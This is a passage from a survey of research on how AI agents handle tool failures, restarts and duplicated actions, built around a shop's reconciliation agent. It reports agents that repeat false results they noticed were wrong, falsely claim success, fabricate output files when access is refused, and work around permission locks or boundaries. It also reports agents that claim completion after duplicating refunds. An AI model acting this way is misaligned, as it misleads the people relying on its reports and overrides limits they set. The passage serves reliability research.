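Such faults are common in real services. Dip and colleagues sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases, and 11 of them returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one request. The worst count was 691 times too large.

### Agents that notice and answer anyway

Detecting a fault is of little use if the agent still reports the faulty result. In Dip and colleagues' main test, seven models with downloadable weights had to count the records in a catalogue that met certain conditions. Under quiet faults, they gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. When the harness warned them that a result had failed its check, they still gave a wrong count in 70.1%. An earlier version of the warning had lowered the agents' stated confidence from 1.00 to 0.43, so they had registered the warning. When the harness also told them they could answer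 "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2%, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the suspect number, 1.7% were wrong.

Withholding numbers prevents wrong answers but does not recover the right ones. If a quarter of tasks have a quiet fault, the measured rates imply that agents with SilentGuard would give about 65 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 tasks and leave the rest unanswered, compared with about 68 right and 22 wrong for unguarded agents. For most businesses that would be a good trade. The protection is weaker for faults the designers did not anticipate. On six new types, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

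Reasoning records also show that models can notice an error without reporting it. Yang and colleagues altered the output of a tool that runs code, then read the reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the final answer repeated the false number. The models noted a conflict in 88% and 96% of these runs and mentioned the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all 14 models studied, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false search results or calculations warned the user. Six of the models adopted false calculations more often when the tool returned them (40.2% of cases) than when the user supplied them (1.8%), although the models had no tool to call in the second condition.

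Part of the problem may be that nobody has told the agent how to report a failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found that none of the standard prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks covers what to do when a tool fails. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, by always giving it an unusable tool result. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool's status was "error", but it did in up to 45.3% of cases when the status was "ok", depending on the type of fault. Requiring it to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED cut dishonest answers overall from 14.10% to 0.87%. However, these faults were visible in the result, such as a value replaced by "[REDACTED]", so the same requirement would probably do little for a truncated list that looks complete.

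When a user pushes for an answer, an agent can falsely report success even after a tool has visibly failed. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 scenarios with visible tool failures, and 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. Among the three larger models, the rate was near zero for neutral requests and 85.0% when the user insisted on a choice between given options. The scenarios also differed in content, so the pressure may not explain the whole gap. Requiring the models to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) reduced false claims to 0.8%. Neither this test nor the one by Sethi and colleagues included tools that worked, so they cannot show whether such forms also make agents reject good results.

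### Tests with newer models

The agents tested by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues were small or mid-range by the standards of late 2026, but stronger models have shown the same weakness. Yang and colleagues put 90 of their search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. When the models saw the planted falsehood, they repeated it in 49–59% of cases. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they repeated it in 33–40% of cases.

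Dip and colleagues ran their counting tasks on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna. With no guard, Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of runs with a fault, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. A warning from the harness reduced Sol's rate to 11.3% but left Terra at 53.9% and Luna at 63.2%. When the models were told to run the consistency check themselves, they almost stopped giving wrong counts, but their accuracy on tasks with no fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer. When the harness withheld suspect numbers, at most 1.4% of answers were wrong and accuracy on tasks with no fault was 98.1%.

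None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so we don't yet know how well the strongest current models notice quiet faults. The tasks are also short. Kraishan stopped each run at 15 tool calls and Kaynar and colleagues at 20 steps, while the shop's agent makes about forty calls on a normal night. In a longer run, an agent might notice a truncated list later, when the refunds don't add up, or it might already have acted on the wrong figures by then.

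## Retrying, finding another way, or stopping

An agent that notices a fault can repeat the call, repeat it after a longer wait, switch to another tool, revise its plan, ask a person or stop. Repeating the call suits transient faults, while persistent ones need another approach or a person. The agent often can't tell which kind it faces from the error message. "Service unavailable" could mean that the service is restarting and will be back in ten seconds, or that it has shut down permanently.

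Each failed retry is evidence that the fault is persistent. Suppose the shop's agent hits a fault that is equally likely to be transient or persistent, and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a transient fault. The first retry has a 25% chance of working. If it fails, the probability that the fault is persistent rises to 67%, and a second retry has a 17% chance of working. After two failures, the probability that the fault is persistent is 80%, and a third retry has a 10% chance of working. This is why most advice is to retry once or twice and then do something else.

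Kaynar and colleagues wrote a guide along these lines for the model that supervised their agents. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, built a similar one into a harness. Together they recommend roughly the following:

| Fault | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, busy service, locked database | Repeat the call, waiting longer each time | Use an equivalent tool or report |
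| Rejected arguments | Correct the call and send it again | Report |
| File not found | List the files and look for the right name | Report that it is missing |
| Truncated or malformed data | Repeat the call once | Use another tool or treat the data as unavailable |
| Sources that disagree | Check an independent source | Ask a person |
| Permission denied, login required | Use another source, without repeating the call | Report |
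| Repeated actions with no progress | Replan from the last sound point | Ask a person or stop |

Repeating a call is safe only if a second request does no harm, so retrying a refund needs more care than retrying a download. Retries also need a shared budget, because several layers of software may retry at once. If the payment company's software library, the harness and the model each make up to three attempts, one broken call can become 27 requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists "retry budgets that do not multiply" among 30 decisions that harness builders face, and Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item for it.

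### What recovery is worth over a long run

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability p, the agent repairs a share r of its errors, and any unrepaired error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

success = (1 − p × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs no errors, it completes a 100-step task 13% of the time. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it completes the task 82% of the time. To reach 95%, it would have to repair 97.4% of its errors. For the shop's forty nightly calls, repairing 90% of errors raises the chance of completing all forty from 45% to 92%.

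The formula assumes that errors and repairs at one step are independent of those at every other step. In practice, errors tend to cluster. Outages might break thirty calls on one night and none for the rest of the month, which leaves more error-free nights than the formula predicts. But an agent that can't repair the first of those thirty calls probably can't repair the others either. One wrong figure can also cause errors in every step that uses it.

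### How often agents recover

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, measured recovery separately for loud and quiet faults and for transient and persistent ones. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. In each task, the output of one tool feeds the next, as when an agent looks up a share price and converts it to euros. A quarter of the tasks have no alternative route. The others have substitutes for single tools, for groups of tools, or for both. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of the four kinds of fault, which makes 2,000 instances. If several tools could do the same job, the fault affects whichever one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by chance.

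An agent recovers if it retries a transient fault, finds a way around a persistent one, or stops when there is no way around. These are the average recovery rates of nine models, all of which had a prompt warning them that tools might fail:

| | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Quiet | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents notice most loud faults, so the fall from 81.4% to 38.1% probably reflects poor choices about what to do next. Agents did best when a failed tool had a direct substitute, and worse when it had no alternative or when the alternatives involved several tools at once.

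The warning, which also outlined recovery strategies, made a large difference. With no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks. Under loud transient faults, it completed 49.0% with the standard prompt and 75.5% with the warning. Under quiet transient faults, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 6.8% to 43.3%. Kraishan, by contrast, found that an instruction to check every result had almost no effect. This may be because the quiet faults were of different kinds. Kraishan's wrong values were plausible, while Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count, which an alert agent could recognise as wrong without outside evidence.

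Larger models recovered only slightly more often. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on fault-free tasks but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery. However, six models from four families are weak evidence for a trend.

Iannillo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using two sizes of one model, gpt-oss, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. They ran both in three agent frameworks, under three injector settings, on 25 tasks with three repeats, or 1,350 runs in total. To get a realistic mix of faults, they had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect tools to agents. In the resulting mix, 91% of faults were persistent. The share in everyday service is probably lower, because people seldom report a problem that goes away by itself.

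Under these faults, a model judge's average score for task completion fell by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Agents still finished 88–97% of runs, depending on the framework and model, so most of the loss came from worse answers rather than crashes. The larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points lower to 37 higher, so model size could still have a sizeable effect in either direction.

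The three frameworks also led agents to respond differently to failures. In one, the agent usually switched to another tool. In the other two, it more often stopped calling tools and answered with the information it already had. Such answers can score well without any support from tools. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and received 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task.

### Why self-correction needs outside feedback

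The simplest response to an error is to ask the model to think again. Kaynar and colleagues report that *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that self-correction without outside feedback often makes answers worse. Later work has had more success by giving the model something new to reason about.

*Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that adds a note to a suspect tool result, stating what is wrong with it and which tools could help. The experiment ran four models with and without the notes on 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with quiet faults. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), by Woo, Conde and Reviriego, reports that the notes raised success from 10.9% to 28.1%.

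Agents can also get feedback from their own tools. When *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* corrupted models' weights, agents recovered from 3–26% of malformed tool calls, depending on the model. Some noticed that the intended change had not happened, and others compared the call with the tool's specification. Agents never recovered when the model got stuck repeating a single token, because its output contained no action and the harness ended the run.

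Woo and colleagues found that a model's response to an error depends on where the error message appears in the conversation, as well as on what it says. The harness normally puts the error in a tool message. The right response to a transient fault was to repeat the call, but when models got only the tool message and no further guidance, five of six did so in at most 37% of cases. When a note in the user's part of the conversation restated the error, the same five models almost always responded correctly to transient faults and to errors they could fix.

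That version also deleted the failed call from the conversation, which caused Llama 3.1 8B to keep calling tools after errors it could not fix. Even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again", it stopped in none of 60 cases. When a new user message followed the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60.

Woo and colleagues then built a version that keeps the failed call and adds the note after it. On ToolMaze's loud faults, this raised pass rates by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. The software has to infer the type of fault from the wording of the error, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's loud errors. A rival setup that was given the type of every fault scored another 17–19 points higher. This suggests that tools should report the type of fault so that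 the model doesn't have to infer it.

### Recovery by rule and by training

Suresh Babu and Agrawal tested whether matching the response to the fault works better than retrying. Their harness classifies each fault, picks a suitable response from a table, and checks the outcome. On 100 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for retrying alone and 93.8% for replanning from scratch. With only one recovery attempt, the harness succeeded in 94.0% of runs, retrying in 85.3%, and replanning in 88.2%. With five attempts, all three methods succeeded in at least 99% of runs, so choosing the right response matters most when few attempts are allowed.

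These runs used fixed code in place of a language model. In a smaller test with a live model, all three methods completed every task, so there is no evidence yet that the table makes a live agent more successful than plain retries. The simulation may also have overstated how well retrying works, because it generated faults anew on each attempt, so a retry could fix even stale data.

An earlier project, *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), trained models to recover from failures. It cut off recorded tool-use sessions at their first failure, had GPT-5 write a recovery for each, and trained four models on more than 50,000 of these examples. During use, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 known failures and follows the recorded remedy. With both the training and the lookup, Gemma 3 12B's recovery rate rose from 23.8% to 89.7%. Training on successful sessions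 alone gave a rate of 32.8%.

Without the lookup, the full system's rate fell to 61.4%, so about 43% of the gain depended on being able to look up remedies. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results. The models may therefore have partly learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 scores highly, and the results are weak evidence of how well they would recover when using real services.

### Why one study finds little damage from faults

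Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling questions, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each call had a 20% chance of a fault. Most models came close to the maximum score for fault robustness, which is

robustness = min(success rate with faults / success rate without faults, 1)

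By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt would score 0.64 on ToolMaze's loud transient faults and 0.08 on its quiet persistent ones. The average marks from Iannillo and colleagues give a ratio of 0.40.

Much of the gap probably comes from how few faults the agents saw. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the injector itself makes up to three recovery attempts before returning an error to the agent. These attempts succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the real code works the same way, the share of calls on which the agent sees a fault is

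0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

Only about 19% of ten-call runs would then contain a visible fault. An agent that failed every one of those runs and did as well as usual on the others would still score about 0.81.

The tests also differ in other ways:

| | GAIA and τ-bench | ToolMaze | gpt-oss experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the agent sees | About 2% of calls | One per task or branch | About four per run |
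| Faults with an error message | 90% | Half | 71% |
| Persistent faults | Almost none | Half | 91% |
| Score | Ratio of success rates | Recovery rate and success rate | Judge's marks out of 10 |
| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Nine, of which six have downloadable weights | Two sizes of one model |

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason. Both of the larger comparisons included GPT-5.5, and its success rate on ToolMaze fell from 70.0% without faults to an average of 31.2% across the four kinds of fault. The kind of fault matters more. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 68.0% of ToolMaze tasks under loud transient faults, compared with 69.8% without faults. ReliabilityBench also found little damage from timeouts alone.

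The findings are compatible because good agents cope well with occasional faults that produce a clear error and soon pass, but much less well with faults that persist or produce no error. A near-perfect robustness score would suggest that an agent can handle brief network trouble at the shop's payment company. It would be little evidence that the agent can handle a night when the company withdraws the download tool or starts sending incomplete lists.

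### Faults and limits

A denied permission, a spending cap or a suspended account may be a limit, meaning a restriction that someone set on purpose, rather than a fault. The shop's owner wants the agent to overcome faults and respect limits, but both can produce the same error message. "Permission denied" might come from a file that a faulty script locked by accident or from a folder that the owner wants to keep private. The agent can wait out a rate limit that resets in thirty seconds, but it should treat one that resets tomorrow as a limit on tonight's work.

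Tests can reward opposite responses to the same error message. When Kaynar and colleagues let their agents change file permissions, DeepSeek-V4 went from rarely to usually recovering from a locked file, while the smaller Llama's recovery rate rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The lock was a planted fault, so removing it counted as a repair. In AgentCheck, an agent passes the permission test only if it reports the denial and does not work around it. An agent that unlocks files whenever it can would do well on the first test and fail the second. A more capable agent can also be much better at removing locks, as in the first test, which is dangerous if someone put the lock there for a reason.

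Agents don't reliably stop at a limit. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in 67% of runs with one Qwen model and 50% with a larger one. It wrote a results file in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, and must have made up the contents. When the researchers added a note explaining that neither retrying nor changing the request would help, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs, after one request each time, and never wrote a file. In cybersecurity tests during 2026, some agents went beyond the intended boundaries and into real systems.

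Since error messages are a poor guide, the owner should decide in advance which obstacles the agent may remove. The shop's agent may renew an expired access key, for example, but may not open a new account if the payment company suspends the old one. The harness also needs to track whether anyone is available to answer questions, which Joshi describes as the difference between "watched" and "unwatched" turns. If the agent needs permission at 2 a.m., it has to leave a message and do without an answer. It can still match the orders for which it has charges, hold back doubtful refunds, and send a summary by 6 a.m. listing what is missing and what it needs permission to do.

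## Surviving restarts and interrupted actions

If the shop's server restarts at 3 a.m., the agent stops at whatever step it has reached. This creates two problems that better reasoning alone cannot solve. The agent may lose its notes and half-finished work, and a model can't deduce the contents of a file that no longer exists. And if the agent had just requested a refund and was waiting for the reply, it can't tell whether the refund went through. Solving either problem depends mostly on the harness, the machine it runs on, and the services it calls.

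### Containers, checkpoints and grace periods

Developers often deploy an agent in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. A platform such as Docker starts and stops the containers. A restart stops the program and starts it again in the same container. A replacement, which is the usual way to install an update, discards the old container along with any files the program wrote inside it. What survives depends on where the agent keeps its state:

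| Where the state is | After a restart | After a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The program's memory | Lost | Lost |
| A file inside the container | Kept | Lost |
| A volume (storage outside the container) or an external database | Kept | Kept |

LangChain's *Durable execution*, a guide to its agent framework LangGraph, describes how a program can save checkpoints as it works and resume from the last one. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) explains that LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every step by default. A sudden stop therefore loses at most the step in progress, which then runs again from its beginning. If the shop's harness saves a checkpoint after each tool call and the server restarts during call 31, the agent resumes with the first 30 results. The agent would have to start over if the harness saved only at the end of the night.

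A platform normally warns a program before stopping it. According to Docker, the main program in a container receives a termination signal, then a kill signal if it is still running after a grace period, which is 10 seconds by default for Linux containers. LangGraph's production server needs a much longer grace period because it waits up to 180 seconds by default for running work to finish after the termination signal, according to LangChain.

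Suppose an update begins when the shop's agent needs another 60 seconds to finish matching orders. Docker sends the termination signal, and the server stops accepting new work but lets the agent continue, because it allows 180 seconds for running work to finish. Ten seconds later, Docker kills the server with 50 seconds of matching still to do. Docker and LangGraph have both behaved as documented, but their time limits are incompatible. The operator can fix this by setting Docker's grace period somewhat above 180 seconds, which also leaves time for clean-up.

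A longer grace period doesn't help much if runs last far longer than three minutes. In July 2026, a customer of LangChain's hosted service described such a case in a post on the company's forum, *Long-running run getting cancelled by aggressive workers scale down*. During about two and a half hours of heavy testing, server shutdowns cancelled seven runs, and the service resumed each from a checkpoint. But two of the longest, which needed more than 20 minutes, were interrupted by further shutdowns. Both failed permanently after three attempts, the default limit.

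Frequent checkpoints make this less likely. Suppose shutdowns arrive at random, once an hour on average, and a run needs 30 minutes. Without checkpoints, each attempt must run for the full 30 minutes without a shutdown, which has a probability of e^(−0.5), or 61%. All three attempts fail about 6% of the time. With very frequent checkpoints, the run fails only if three shutdowns interrupt its 30 minutes of work, which happens about 1.4% of the time. A checkpoint can't divide a single model call, though, and the customer expected some future calls to last up to 20 minutes.

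When shutting down, newer versions of the server can pause an eligible run at the end of its current step and hand it to another machine. LangChain does not count these handovers towards the limit of three attempts, and has enabled them by default since a test release of version 0.20.

### Fourteen obligations that neither side documents

The clash between 10 and 180 seconds is one of 14 that Mastouri and colleagues found by comparing LangGraph's documentation with that of Docker, Docker Compose and Kubernetes, three platforms for running containers. They express each clash as an operational contract, a guarantee that a deployment must provide so that the agent still works after a routine platform event. Claude Opus 5.5 searched the documentation for conflicting pairs of statements, and a script checked every quotation against its source. Two of the researchers independently judged the 45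 candidates, rejected 11 and merged the other 34 into 14 contracts.

The researchers then looked for LangGraph projects on GitHub, where developers share code, that came with files for running them in a container. Automatic filters left 574 projects, and reading each one left 433 that deploy a single agent system. At least one contract applied to 327 of them (75.5%). The table counts only systems whose files settled the question:

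| What the deployment must guarantee | Systems that break it |
|---|---|
| Saved state survives a restart | 99 of 265 (37.4%) |
| Saved state survives a replacement | 110 of 265 (41.5%) |
| All copies of the agent reach the same state | 3 of 19 |
| The database is ready before the agent sets it up | 6 of 42 |
| The grace period is long enough for running work | 8 of 8 |
| The termination signal reaches the program | 3 of 15 |
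| The agent saves its progress during a run | 1 of 9 |
| The server restarts after a crash | 6 of 7 |
| An update leaves a worker running | 7 of 8 |
| Releasing rented resources doesn't depend on an orderly shutdown | 14 of 22 |
| Repeating an interrupted step does no harm | Unclear from files |
| Interrupted runs resume | Unclear from files |
| The memory limit fits all simultaneous runs | Unclear from files |
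| Users can reconnect to an interrupted answer | Unclear from files |

The first two rows cover the 265 systems designed to carry conversations, paused runs or memories from one request to the next. Of the 99 that lose this state on a restart, 77 have no lasting storage. The other 22 include a database or similar store but don't save the agent's state to it. Of the 56 systems that pause to wait for a person, 23 lose the paused run on a restart. If the shop's agent ran on one of these and left the owner a question at 2 a.m., a restart at 3 a.m. would erase the work waiting for the answer.

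Keeping state also doesn't guarantee that the work will resume. Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 have no mechanism for resuming an interrupted run, including 28 that preserve their state. In the shop's case, the notes would be intact the next morning, but the reconciliation would still be half done.

Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems to see what happens when a container stops, which files alone can't show. They caused seven kinds of event, including restarts, replacements, kills and crashes of the server program, three times each. All the systems used the same small model, and a program in front of it recorded every request. This program could also delay a request for up to 60 seconds so that the event happened during a run. To test saved state, the researchers replayed old conversations, caused the event, and asked a question that depended on an earlier message.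 If that message appeared in the recorded request, the system had kept it, regardless of how the model answered.

The researchers predicted 16 failures from the files, and 14 of them occurred. The other two predicted failures were both for one system, whose ready-made software image contained protections that the project's files did not show. Seven of the eight predicted successes also occurred, and the test of the eighth was inconclusive.

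In the live tests, the mismatched grace periods delayed runs but lost none. On both systems tested, Docker killed the server before running work had finished, but the server resumed and completed every run 10 to 221 seconds later. However, the server repeated the interrupted step, including its model call. If that step had issued a refund, the customer might have received two. A research agent in the same tests had no way to resume, so sending its request again repeated every model call from the beginning.

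To see whether developers meet these problems outside an experiment, the researchers searched 39,261 code changes, change requests and problem reports. They found 122 repairs of failures caused by such platform events, and 111 of these addressed one of the contracts. The most common aims were handling interrupted runs (23 repairs) and keeping state through a restart (19). Although the failures arise in deployment, 78% of the repairs changed only the application's code, which may explain why a third were incomplete. Of 13 repairs meant to let work finish before a shutdown, 11 added code to finish the work but left the platform's 10-second limit in place.

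All of these systems use LangGraph, and some are small projects, since the threshold was ten stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. Mastouri and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because they counted a contract as broken only when they could prove it from the files. But an operator may add a volume or a longer grace period without publishing the change. The 37.4% therefore describes published agent software, and deployed services could do better or worse.

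### When the reply never arrives

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a support ticket and loses the reply. Suppose the shop's agent tries to add the comment "Refund of $40 approved" to a ticket and the connection drops. The ticket system may have added the comment, or the request may never have reached it.

If the agent retries and the comment was already there, the ticket now shows two approvals, and whoever handles payments might send $80. If the agent assumes success and the comment is missing, nobody pays the customer, but the agent's notes record the refund as settled. If the agent stops, it does no further damage, but the refund waits until a person looks into it. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) discusses a fourth response, undoing the action, which is also risky when the outcome is unknown. An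 agent that refunds a charge as a precaution gives money away if the charge never went through.

How much harm a retry does depends on the action. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, but adding a comment twice leaves two comments. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries after a lost reply duplicated the action in all 400 trials on tasks with no protection against repeats. They never duplicated it on a task that changed a database's structure, because the database had a rule against duplicate entries and rejected the second attempt.

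AWS asks developers to choose a policy for each step of a long-running program. An "at least once" step runs again after an interruption, which suits reads and idempotent writes. An "at most once" step with retries turned off suits actions such as charging a card. It prevents double charges, but the charge may never happen.

### Checking before retrying

The natural remedy is to check the ticket before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a harness that does this and found significantly fewer duplicates at every fault rate tested. But the check doesn't always show whether the first request succeeded. As *RetryBench* (2026) points out, the check can find nothing because the request failed, because it is still in progress, or because it succeeded but the result isn't visible yet.

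Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much this matters. The experiment gave nine models tasks on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. In total it covered 25,930 runs. These are the results for six strong models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5:

| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
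|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still in transit and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strong models almost always checked before retrying, which is why they did so well when only the reply was lost. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs. Every task also ended with an instruction to do each thing exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for a mixed group of six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved.

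An agent that checks whether an action went through before retrying it can still repeat the action if the first request is in transit. Li proves that this problem is unavoidable for any agent that relies only on checking. Suppose a refund request times out on both Monday and Tuesday, and each time a check finds no refund. Monday's request was lost, so the agent has to retry at some point or the customer never gets the money. Tuesday's request is stuck in a queue and will go through in an hour. Until it does, the agent observes the same things as on Monday, so it retries on Tuesday too and the customer gets two refunds.

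An agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest time a request can stay in transit, which few services publish. It can then wait that long, check whether the action was done, and safely retry if it wasn't. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes completed every action without duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays varied between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that waited a full hour did so in only 84% of runs, and its runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes.

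An unreliable check can also do more harm than no check. When a service offered no way to look up past actions, the strong models usually asked a simulated human operator for help, and they duplicated 13% of actions. When a lookup existed, they relied on it and duplicated about 30%. An announcement that the harness would check before any repeat had a similar effect. In runs with a request in transit, the share of cases where GPT-6 Sol asked for help fell from 12% to 3%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

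The owner would rarely learn of these mistakes from the agent. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without acting again. In the Tuesday night example, both refund requests would carry the same key, so the service would refund the customer only once.

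The idea comes from research on storage and databases. Xu cites RIFL, a 2015 software layer for storage systems, which records the identity and result of each request so that repeating a request has no further effect.

In Li's experiment, only two of the eleven kinds of action that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key. When Li made all eleven accept keys, agents used them in 98% of runs and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models. When the original request was still in transit, none of the 432 retries that reused its key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

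A key therefore has to be in place before the first attempt and stay the same for every retry. It also has to be attached at the right level, because many software libraries retry failed requests automatically, without the model's involvement. When Li switched on such retries without keys, the share of runs in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Agents often can't tell from a tool's standard description whether it is safe to repeat a call. Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the MCP standard. The standard has a yes-or-no field for whether a tool is idempotent, but no field for a key or for a way to look up what happened to an earlier request. About a quarter of the descriptions left all four of the standard's fields blank. The share was nearly half excluding one publisher that supplied 45% of the tools. A tool can still accept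 a key as an ordinary input, but the agent then has to learn this for each tool separately.

### Ledgers and reconciliation

After a restart, the agent can reuse a key only if something saved it. Saving the key is one purpose of an action ledger, a lasting record of what the agent is about to do. Databases have long used the same principle, called write-ahead logging, and record each change before making it. For the ticket comment, the harness records the action and its key, marks the action as in progress, sends the request, and marks the action as done when the confirmation arrives. If the harness wrote the entry only after sending the request, a crash between the two steps would leave no record of the request.

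The ledger alone still can't answer every question. It depends on when the crash happened:

| The crash comes | Ledger entry | Comment on the ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the harness records the action | None | No |
| After the entry, before the request | In progress | No |
| After the comment appears, before the confirmation | In progress | Yes |
| After the harness records the confirmation | Done | Yes |

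The ledger shows "in progress" whether or not the comment exists, so the harness has to check the ticket system, a step called reconciliation. If the comment is there, the harness marks the action as done. If the check confirms that the request never took effect, the harness sends it again with the same key. If the result is unclear, the action stays unresolved and the harness should report it. Ordinary code should keep the ledger, because an agent may record an action as done when it isn't.

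A task with several actions may also need a way to reverse the completed ones if a later one fails. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long database transaction into a series of smaller ones. The system guarantees that either all of them complete or "compensating transactions" make up for those that did. The shop could treat "charge the customer, then reserve the item" as a saga. If the item is out of stock, the agent refunds the charge.

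Sagas work less well outside a database. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a €1,500 budget books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts it over budget, so it cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. They also note that the parts of a database system run a recovery procedure that eventually settles an uncertain outcome. An independent online service isn't required to run one, so the outcome may remain unknown unless the service offers a way to check.

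### Testing the safeguards separately

Xu tested what each of these safeguards contributes. The experiment replayed 96 recorded responses from two models to 24 constructed cases through different versions of a harness, so no model ran during the trials. Each action added an alert to a small test database, updated a ticket in it, or changed the status of a case if its current status was the expected one. The database kept a count of what happened, separate from the harness's ledger. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. In each set, 4,000 trials were fault-free controls. The others covered ten kinds of fault, including crashes at chosen moments, lost replies, repeated requests and tampering with the harness's records.

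With all safeguards on, none of 200 crashes and repeated requests led to a repeated effect, which is strong evidence that the mechanism worked as designed. Each of three simpler versions, with no action ledger or protection against repeats, repeated the effect in 117 of 200 cases. This count is weaker evidence of harm, because it includes repeated ticket updates that may have left the ticket unchanged. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and 34 of those 66 were ticket updates.

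Xu then switched off reconciliation but kept the keys and the ledger. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the harness crashed just after the action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Preventing duplicates is not the same as recovery, since an agent that never sent the request would also create no duplicates. Here the ticket has exactly one comment, as it should, but the harness can't confirm this, so it can't safely go on to tell the customer.

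The figure of 100 out of 100 is partly a result of how Xu built the harness, which reported the outcome of an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of resending the request with the same key. Li proves that resending with the same key until the service confirms the action also produces exactly one effect, if the service returns the original result each time. Keys can then be used to determine the outcome as well as prevent duplicates, but if the service only discards repeats, the harness still needs to check what happened.

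When Xu removed the ledger and the functions tied to it, successful recoveries fell from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. Xu removed them all at once, so the test can't show which mattered most.

The full set of safeguards ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the simplest version, at 3.0 actions per second against 20.6 on Windows and 42 against 319 on Linux. This slowdown could be a serious problem for a busy service. For the shop's forty nightly calls, it would add about 11 seconds at the Windows speeds if the calls run one after another. The safeguards can also stop work that would otherwise finish. The harness did not mark an action as done without a saved record of it, so when Xu made record saving fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. If the shop's disk is full one night, the agent might issue every refund correctly but be unable to confirm any of them.

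These results come from one harness running on one machine at a time. The Windows and Linux trials replayed the same 24 cases, so they do not independently confirm each other. Xu also built the target database, which always honoured keys and could report what it had done, but a real payment company might support neither. The trials also did not cover failures that involve several machines. For example, a replacement agent might start on a list of refunds while the old agent, cut off from the network but still running, is halfway through the same list.

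## Upkeep over weeks of service

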